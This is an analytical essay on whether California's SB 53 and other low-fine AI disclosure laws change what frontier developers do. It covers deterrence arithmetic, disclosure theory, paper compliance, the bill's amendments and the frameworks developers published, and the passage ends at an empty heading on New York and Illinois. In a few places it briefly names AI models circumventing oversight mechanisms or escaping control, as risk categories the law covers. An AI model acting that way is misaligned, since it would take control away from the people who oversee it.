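# How AI laws with small fines affect what developers do

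## Why a small fine might still change conduct, and why it might not

Several governments now require AI companies to publish or report information about their systems, with very small fines for failing to do so. The best-known of these laws is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Among other duties, the larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they test for and limit severe risks. New York City's rule on hiring software and South Korea's national AI act also carry small fines, while Japan's national AI act carries none.

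A low-penalty law is one whose largest realistic fine is too small, relative to a company's revenue, to determine what the company does. Such a law might still change conduct because the company could lose customers or staff when a violation becomes public, or have to answer in court for its published promises. But the company might also publish a well-written document and carry on as before.

SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute treats a frontier developer as "large" once it and its affiliates take in more than $500 million a year. For a company just over that line, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated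 it* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, which means that together they take in $1 million roughly every five minutes. *An update on AI's most important number*, written by You and Bye for the research group Epoch AI, gives more than $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic, so the maximum fine equals at most about thirteen minutes of OpenAI's revenue or about eight minutes of Anthropic's.

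Legislators chose SB 53's small fine, using amendments to cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to a developer's computing costs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximums as 10% of those costs for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a developer with $1 billion in computing costs, that would have meant fines of up to $100 million and then $300 million, large enough to matter financially.

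### The deterrence comparison

Suppose a company weighs the expected cost of breaking the law against the cost of obeying it. It complies when

p×F + r×R > c + e

where:

- F is the fine, and p the chance of having to pay it.
- R is the reputational penalty, meaning what the company loses because customers, investors, staff or officials trust it less. The chance that non-compliance becomes known and brings that loss is r.
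- c is the cost of complying, such as testing, staff time and legal review.
- e is the extra legal exposure that a truthful disclosure creates, for instance an admission that a plaintiff can quote.

Suppose c is $5 million, p is 0.2 and F is $1 million, leaving out reputation and e. These figures are invented and do not estimate anything about a real company. The expected fine is $200,000, a twenty-fifth of the cost of complying. Better enforcement would not help much, since even if the fine were certain, it would be $1 million, still less than $5 million. The "per violation" wording might help, but at the same odds it would take 25 violations, each fined at the full amount, for the expected fines to equal the cost of complying.

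If r is 0.05 and R is $500 million, the expected reputational loss is $25 million. Adding this loss brings the left-hand side to $25.2 million, of which the fine accounts for less than 1%, and the company complies.

If e rises from zero to $30 million, the right-hand side becomes $35 million, and the company now does better by breaking the law and keeping quiet. The switch happens when e reaches $20.2 million. With e at $30 million, r would have to rise from 5% to about 7% for the company to comply again. A modest change in how likely outsiders are to notice, or in how much trouble an honest document causes, can therefore matter more than any plausible change in the fine.

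Setting r below p, as these figures do, may be a mistake, because it implies that most fines do the company little harm. A successful suit by the attorney general is itself news, and people who would never read a safety framework can understand a headline. If every fine brought the full reputational loss, r would be at least 0.2, the left-hand side would be at least $100.2 million, and the company would comply even with e at $30 million. The reputational loss from the official finding would then be the main reason to comply, and the size of the fine would hardly matter. Most research on whether customers and investors react this way covers other industries, and it often uses share prices.

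The comparison also ignores that lawyers, safety staff and executives inside one company may want different things, and that many firms obey laws without doing this arithmetic. A truthful report of bad results can damage a company's reputation as well as lead to lawsuits, and e could include that damage. The formula still helps locate disagreements. People who expect SB 53 to work usually think r×R is large, while people who expect little from it usually think R is small or e is large.

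### How a disclosure duty could reach practice

The most familiar way a disclosure law changes conduct is through outsiders who read the disclosure and react to it. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) call this an "action cycle" in *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies. A law forces a company to publish something. Readers find it relevant and change what they buy, invest in or campaign for. The company notices, works out why, and changes its practice. The cycle can fail at any step. Their favorite success story is Los Angeles County, where since 1998 restaurants have had to post in their windows a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, kitchens got cleaner, and hospitalizations for food-borne illness dropped.

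Very few people choose a chatbot by its developer's safety framework. The readers who matter for frontier AI are more likely to be business customers, investors, journalists and researchers, who can explain the framework simply to everyone else. Companies may also act before anyone reacts, as Fung and colleagues note that managers who worry about market share or reputation often try to predict the response and adjust in advance. The law firm Steptoe already lists lost goodwill among AI users alongside the fines in its guidance to AI companies on SB 53, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

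A reporting duty can change a company even if no outsider reads the report, because somebody has to measure a thing before reporting it. When US legislation made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some of them said that this made them look at the total and respond to it for the first time. Staff who already wanted a change can also use the new duty to argue for it. These effects depend on the law requiring information that management did not already have. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, which could bring a neglected question to the attention of senior people. The requirement could also do very little, because a developer that does few assessments would not have much to report.

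Records and promises can also become evidence under other laws. The clearest precedent is mortgage lending in the United States. Banks must disclose the demographics of their lending, but their executives are unlikely to be aware of the patterns in day-to-day business. When a bank wants to merge with another, however, it has to satisfy the Community Reinvestment Act, a separate law on lending to local communities. Community groups can then show regulators the disclosed figures, and executives become very sensitive to them. Similarly, if something goes wrong at an AI developer, a regulator or plaintiff suing under another statute could compare the developer's published commitments with what it did. SB 53's $1 million ceiling does not apply to such a claim, because the act preserves existing rights and remedies, according to its text in AGORA. The act also requires a developer that redacts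 a published document to keep the redacted material for five years.

This also accounts for much of e. Plaintiffs can use a candid record against the company, so it has a reason to keep the record thin. It also has a reason to avoid precise promises, because it can be punished for breaking them.

The slowest route is through lawmakers, who may learn from incident reports what to regulate next. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents, which SB 53 requires developers to report and which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered. The legislature also stated in the act that further legislation may be needed if models from smaller companies, or models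 behind the frontier, become dangerous. A developer that fears stricter rules has some reason to behave well now. Fung and colleagues say that chemical companies made drastic cuts in toxic releases after disclosure began, partly to avoid stricter pollution rules. But the California incident reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so no developer can get much credit or blame from them.

### Two opposed expectations

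Fung and colleagues began as skeptics about disclosure and came to think it sometimes works. They distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to choose cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have had an effect but failed to reduce heart disease. The AI equivalent would be a developer that moves staff from testing models to writing reports about the tests.

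In their account, highly effective policies are "doubly embedded", meaning that readers use the information in their ordinary decisions and companies factor readers' reactions into their own. This requires both sides to find the information valuable, understandable and compatible with how they already make decisions. Of eight US policies they examined closely, they rated only corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades as highly embedded in the decisions of the companies disclosing. Safety sheets for workplace chemicals were poorly embedded in workers' decisions. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and many felt unable either to change jobs or to persuade managers to use different chemicals. Notices of plant closings did badly because they arrive sixty days ahead, well after management has decided. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a developer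 may wait until the day it releases a new model to publish the transparency report on it.

They also list six conditions under which disclosure works best:

- A gap in information, which a policy could close, contributes substantially to the problem.
- People agree on how to measure improvement.
- The facts are simple enough to communicate.
- Readers have the will and the ability to act on them.
- Companies are able to improve.
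- Uneven results are acceptable.

Frontier AI does poorly on at least two of these. There is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds. Uneven results are the bigger problem. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded gasoline, which Congress banned instead of requiring labels, because lead can damage children's nervous systems and legislators would not leave some communities more exposed than others. A catastrophe at one careless AI developer would hurt people who never used its products, and its competitors' good conduct would not make up for that.

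Even these advocates of a light-handed tool call substantial fines or other penalties "an essential element of successful systems", because companies have many reasons to minimize or distort what they disclose. They also say these penalties need rigorous enforcement. So even the more favorable of the two theories gives no particular reason to expect a low-penalty law to do well unless some other penalty takes the place of the fine.

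In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is an unsound technique. They surveyed the evidence on loan terms, medical consent, contract fine print, police warnings and other areas, and concluded that disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must identify a real problem, be correct that disclosure suits it, pick the right information and describe it clearly. Companies must interpret the mandate, assemble the data and present it. Readers must obtain the information, understand it and use it well. As an illustration with invented numbers, ten independent steps that each had a 90% chance of success would all succeed only about 35% of the time.

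They add that disclosures can overwhelm people in two ways. First, a single disclosure can be too long to process. The warning that US police read to suspects averages 96 words, while research they cite puts the limit of what people can process at probably under 75. Second, disclosures accumulate. Lawmakers rarely see this because they consider one issue at a time, while a reader has to deal with all the disclosures.

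Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislatures keep passing disclosure laws because disclosure costs the government almost nothing, looks easy and offends few people. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. When a mandate fails, reformers propose more disclosure, and this habit drives out better regulation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, objects that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work.

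That objection seems right for frontier AI, but it answers only part of the critique. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue against standard disclosures to a person who faces a choice, like a borrower or a patient. A safety framework may need only a few dozen specialist readers, and overload is a smaller problem for people whose job is to read it. Consumers also don't need to understand the framework for managers to measure a risk or for plaintiffs to quote a promise. The critique's political argument applies much better to frontier AI. A legislature that has passed a disclosure law can say that it has acted, and pressure for stronger rules may drop. One camp therefore predicts that lawmakers will learn from disclosure what to regulate next, while the other predicts that disclosure will let them stop. The yearly reports under SB 53 have not started, so there is not yet enough evidence from California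 to show which is right.

### Compliance on paper

A company can comply with a law, violate it, or choose symbolic compliance, which means producing the documents the law requires without changing the underlying practice. The deterrence comparison covers only the first two options.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan described the general pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many formal structures in organizations reflect the surrounding society's shared rules about what is proper and rational, which they called "myths", more than what the work needs. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival. Since these structures may fit the actual work badly, the organization decouples the two, keeping the formal structure on display while the work goes on separately. This can happen without anyone lying,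 as when a company sincerely sets up a risk committee but never gives it a decision to make.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how a statute can encourage this. According to a summary of her 1992 article in *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, the US Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance, which they did by creating policies and procedures. Edelman's *Working Law* (University of Chicago Press, 2016) followed the process into the courts. Judges came to defer to such policies and procedures as signs of compliance, so companies had in effect supplied the content of the law that bound them.

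SB 53 gives large developers similar room to shape what compliance means. Each writes its own framework, which must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" that the same few developers largely create. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This is a real check on decoupling stated policy from practice, but a weaker one when the framework makes no definite commitments.

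Paper compliance is tempting because it can cost less than either real compliance or open defiance. In the earlier invented example, with e at zero, real compliance costs $5 million and open defiance has an expected cost of $25.2 million. Suppose that a hollow document costs $1 million to produce, avoids the fine, and carries a 0.5% chance that outsiders discover the gap between the document and the developer's conduct and impose the full $500 million loss. Its expected cost is then $3.5 million. Real compliance becomes cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds 0.8%. Outsiders can easily spot a missing document but not a hollow one, so a law can get every document published and change nothing else. Vague wording makes paper compliance more attractive still by keeping e down.

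Companies can also improve their reported numbers without changing what they do. Fung and colleagues cite research suggesting that some companies made "paper reductions" in toxic pollution by changing their estimating methods or definitions. Still, documents written for show may have some effect, because the people who draft them may start asking colleagues whether the contents are true.

### What would count as a change

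A new document is therefore weak evidence that a law has changed safety practice. Evaluating any law or study requires asking what changed, compared with what, and whether something else could explain the change.

A delayed release, an added test or a dropped product is stronger evidence that a small fine changed a company's conduct than a new page on its website. A published commitment is some evidence if the company had previously avoided making it, and stronger evidence if the company then keeps it to its own disadvantage.

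Many companies were already doing part of what SB 53 requires. According to the law's findings, the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of those frameworks in 2026 is weak evidence of the law's effect. A better test is to compare a company's current frameworks with its earlier ones, or to compare large developers with those below the $500 million threshold, although smaller companies differ from large ones in many other ways.

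A change in a developer's conduct usually has several plausible explanations. A developer that doubled its testing in the spring of 2026 may have done so because of SB 53, because a large customer insisted, or because its new model was much better at breaking into computer networks. The timing of the change helps a little in identifying the cause, but internal records or accounts from the staff who made the decision help much more.

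## California's frontier AI law: its duties and what developers published

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a bill that would have constrained developers much more directly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) explains that SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from deploying models that failed defined safety tests. The bill would also have required a way to shut a covered model down completely, which critics considered technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

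Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and convened a group of experts to advise on one. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The report outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the government checks their claims.

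### How the bill shrank

SB 53 began as a narrower bill, which an early Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes as protecting employees who warn of dangers from AI models. Wiener added the disclosure duties after the experts reported. A later California Legislature analysis describes a civil penalty of unspecified size and whistleblower protections that cover contractors as well as employees.

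Then came the bargaining. An analysis dated 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. Besides cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith
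- raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections
- let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk from internally used models, instead of publishing the assessments
- removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

The cut in the fine probably mattered least, since even $10 million is only about two hours of OpenAI's revenue. Losing the audits was more serious, because a developer that publishes a framework with little behind it relies on outsiders not finding out, and auditors would have had the access to find out.

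It is unclear who asked for which of the late amendments. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall their details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaked trade secrets and bad publicity from whistleblowers. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill, had given "technical assistance". The Senate accepted the amended version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

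### What the law requires

The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a safety framework. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

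The developer has to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. The public rarely sees two of these subjects. One is security for "unreleased model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model. The other is catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

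The developer largely decides what to write under each heading. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer that seldom used outside assessors could apparently say so and comply. This freedom is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding, in the same act, that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Developers must review the framework at least once a year. They may weaken it, but after any material change they must publish the new version with "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

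Developers must publish the transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers must report basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may put all this in a system card. The leading companies already published these technical documents with new models, so those with good ones may have had little to add.

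Large developers must send summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. A developer can set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. Developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

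The act also forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but unreasonable claim still breaks the law. In practice, though, the developer employs the people best placed to know what was reasonable.

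The whistleblower rules are partly a response to that. They protect any "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Developers may not prevent these employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. Safety staff could therefore bring a concern to directors even if their own managers wanted to drop it.

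The state recovers civil penalties "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", so customers and rivals cannot sue under this part of the act. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for it. Outsiders can complain, as they did over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but a complaint does not oblige the Attorney General to sue.

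### Which models it covers

SB 53 covers fewer models than one might expect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Anthropic had by then published a framework to comply with the law. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

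SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a model above that threshold. An outsider who finds a report missing or thin usually cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was exempt. This makes damage to the developer's reputation less likely, because a journalist who suspects a violation must first establish how much computing power the company used. Legislators seem to have anticipated this difficulty, because they required the Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

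### What developers published

Most of the well-known developers had frameworks long before the law required them. At the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four joined later. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve had done so by December 2025. Zhu later collected every public version of such frameworks for *Silent Revision* (2026) and found the same twelve developers. SB 53 therefore did not visibly lead any of the remaining companies to publish one. The table compares what each company had before 1 January 2026 with what it published for the law or afterwards, using the dates and texts in Zhu's collection.

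| Developer | Before the law | For the law, or after it took effect | A notable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025, revised three times by July 2026); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4 | Separate documents for legal duties and voluntary policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Separate documents for legal duties and its own approach |
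| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 December 2025, revised June 2026) | Numerical honesty threshold replaced by general criteria in June |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Eleven commitments added |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | 57 commitments added; a "high" risk model no longer has to stay unreleased |
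| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Revised February 2026 | Discussion of improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework (June 2024) | Version 2.0 (July 2026) | Aim of quarterly evaluations replaced by reviews before and after launch |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, NVIDIA | One framework each (2024 or 2025) | No new version | None |

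The unchanged frameworks in the last row do not show that anyone broke the law. SB 53 requires an update only "as appropriate" and may not cover these companies' models.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights. Anthropic described much of the framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain as a voluntary policy.

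The law's influence is easiest to see in Anthropic's commitment to publish a changelog, with justifications, within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found that this commitment follows SB 53 almost word for word. The changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts them, so readers could not check the changes it described.

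Anthropic also moved a commitment on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework, and the wording became vaguer. Before February 2026, the policy promised plans for audits that included independent validation of risk assessments and periodic testing by renowned outside experts. The compliance framework, which is the document the attorney general can most easily enforce, now describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This change is what one would expect if Anthropic's lawyers worried that precise promises create legal exposure, but it is only one passage, and Anthropic may have had other reasons.

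OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI calls it both its framework under the California law and the public summary of its framework for the EU's Code of Practice. One stated purpose is to "document our current technical and organizational processes", which suggests that most of those processes already existed. For unreleased weights, the document lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as approval by several people. OpenAI also promises to publish justifications for material changes within 30 days.

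OpenAI's process covers internal use more narrowly than the statute does. SB 53 lists catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives the circumvention of oversight as one example. OpenAI applies its process to externally deployed models and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". This wording seems to leave out other internal-use risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help build a weapon. The passage on outside experts is also weak, because OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it could honor without ever consulting any.

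OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have thus each put a minimum in one document and their voluntary commitments in another. If only the first document counts as the framework under SB 53, a developer could break a voluntary promise without facing the penalty for breaking its framework, though lying about the promise would still be illegal. The attorney general could also argue that the voluntary policies count as frameworks whatever they are called, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, and the policies fit that description. A court's ruling on this could matter more than the size of the fine.

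Outsiders can learn little from either document about what happens inside the companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 does not specify what a developer should disclose about internal use. The public statements it cites as examples are brief. OpenAI has said that its research team used its Codex coding tool to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used its Mythos model late in the model's development. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers might already give the state some of this information in their confidential summaries, but the public cannot know whether they do.

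The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also judged that they had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The frameworks' texts support both findings. Meta, for example, added more commitments than any other developer, but in the same revision it changed its response to a "high" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

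### How much of this the law caused

The main rival explanation is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Code requires a safety framework and an assessment of it at least every twelve months. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office each update, with a changelog, within five business days. The AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, with revenue above $40 billion a year, 3% is more than $1.2 billion, or over 1,200 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

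The texts show the influence of both laws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal documents both address "harmful manipulation", such as using a model to interfere in an election. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include this, so the category almost certainly comes from Europe. In June 2026, xAI replaced its honesty threshold with acceptance criteria for "systemic risk", the EU's term. Companies looking for a template would also have found METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written for a hypothetical developer and draws primarily on the EU Code.

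The timing gives a little evidence of which law prompted each document. Anthropic's first compliance framework and xAI's renamed one both appeared in the last two weeks of December 2025, just before the California deadline, and xAI's new title is the statute's term with "AI" spelled out. SB 53 is the best explanation for those two dates, though the xAI revision was modest, with nine material changes by Zhu's count. OpenAI's document and the later xAI and Anthropic revisions came between late May and late July 2026, shortly before the European Commission's power to fine these providers was due to begin in August. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code, so its large revision in April 2026 might be due more to California's law, although the AI Act's underlying duties apply to Meta whether it signs or not.

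Three changes can be attributed more clearly to SB 53 because they have no close European equivalent: the thirty-day deadline for publishing a justification, the regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the rules on whistleblowers in California. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU Code also touches on internal use, but it does so by requiring a description in the report on each model. The summaries are probably the law's most significant addition, since they require a company to report regularly to a government agency on models it may never release. They are also the hardest part to evaluate, because they are secret.

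In at least one case, regulation may have weakened a commitment. Microsoft used to promise to explicitly discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Both California and the EU Code set a minimum of once a year. The change is small, and Microsoft may hold the discussions more often than required. But a legal minimum can become the norm, and SB 53 sets many minimums lower than what the more careful developers were doing.

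Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", once models become more capable or competition intensifies. This is a reasonable case for a law that changes little at first. A developer that stopped publishing risk assessments in 2028 would be breaking the law, whereas stopping in 2024 would have disappointed people but been legal. But the law does much more to keep developers publishing than to preserve the substance of their commitments, since a developer can abandon a commitment openly by publishing a new framework and a justification. The law also can't be credited with preserving a commitment until a company wants to drop it and doesn't.

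CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If legislators can pass only laws that require what companies already do, we should expect high compliance, so it is weak evidence that small fines work.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

The governor's experts had recommended whistleblower protections for all employees, contractors and third parties. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines of the bill and limited these protections to employees in safety roles. The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads, which also cover contractors, and concluded that SB 53 was the weakest on every key measure. It noted that contractors often outnumber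 employees at AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI adds that developers rely on contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and that outside evaluators are also unprotected.

SB 53 can protect employees who report a danger before harm occurs, though the newspaper's comparison table shows no such protection. A covered employee can report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, and a danger can exist before anyone is hurt. The difficulty is that the employee needs reasonable cause to believe a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That is hard to establish about a new technology, and the Institute for Law & AI expects it to discourage people from coming forward. New York, by comparison, protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

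Employees outside safety roles are also protected when they report violations of SB 53. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 added new legal duties, including a developer's duty to follow its own framework. An engineer or a salesperson with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken its framework can now tell the attorney general. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a major success of the act. It also gives developers another reason to write vaguely. Any employee can report a company for skipping outside testing that its framework promises before every release, but skipping outside input that the framework says the company "may" seek is not a violation.

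The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for SB 53's other violations. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to the developer. If a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can award attorney's fees and order temporary relief while the case continues. The developer would probably most want to avoid having to fight the case in public.

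Critics of the act's whistleblower protections differ on how much can still be fixed. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes them but credits the act for requiring secure channels and notices of employees' rights. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the protections are inadequate on their face but that the state's interpretation could fix this. Who is protected depends largely on how "covered employee" is read. A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one might include only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court may have to decide, so an employee considering whether to speak up today cannot be sure of being covered.

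### The law as a source of evidence

The most developed defense of SB 53 would hold even if the law had not yet changed what developers do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from the dilemma that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. It argues that a law requiring companies to produce evidence would ease this dilemma, because legislators could act later with better information. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had made a similar case when Newsom signed the act, calling its transparency measures "evidence-generating".

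On this view, a small fine is tolerable as long as developers produce the documents and the documents are informative, but the second condition is doubtful. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach in which government bodies can verify what companies claim, but legislators removed the audits from SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken a law. Verification therefore depends mostly on whistleblowers and the possibility of a lawsuit. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and that SB 53 should not be the final step in governing advanced AI.

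Some of the report's contributors helped design this approach. Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, co-led the governor's experts and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. These ties are a reason to discount their optimism slightly. Chen's hiring also shows that the state is recruiting people who can read a safety framework critically, and the evidence would be of little use without them.

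Some people who generally dislike regulation also support the act. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of its limited scope but warns that its value depends on how well the state carries it out and whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier". The second warning looks well founded now that a company can advance the frontier with a model below the computing threshold. If the act exempts the most dangerous models, it won't produce the evidence about them that it was meant to.

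The critics want standards as well as disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Stanford Law School's essay makes the same point, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a policy can improve conduct without solving the whole problem. The outcomes should be compared with what would have happened without disclosure. The argument for standards is stronger. If a developer's own assessment found that a model was dangerous, SB 53 would require a summary of that result, but would stop the release only if the developer's framework did.

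### New York and Illinois

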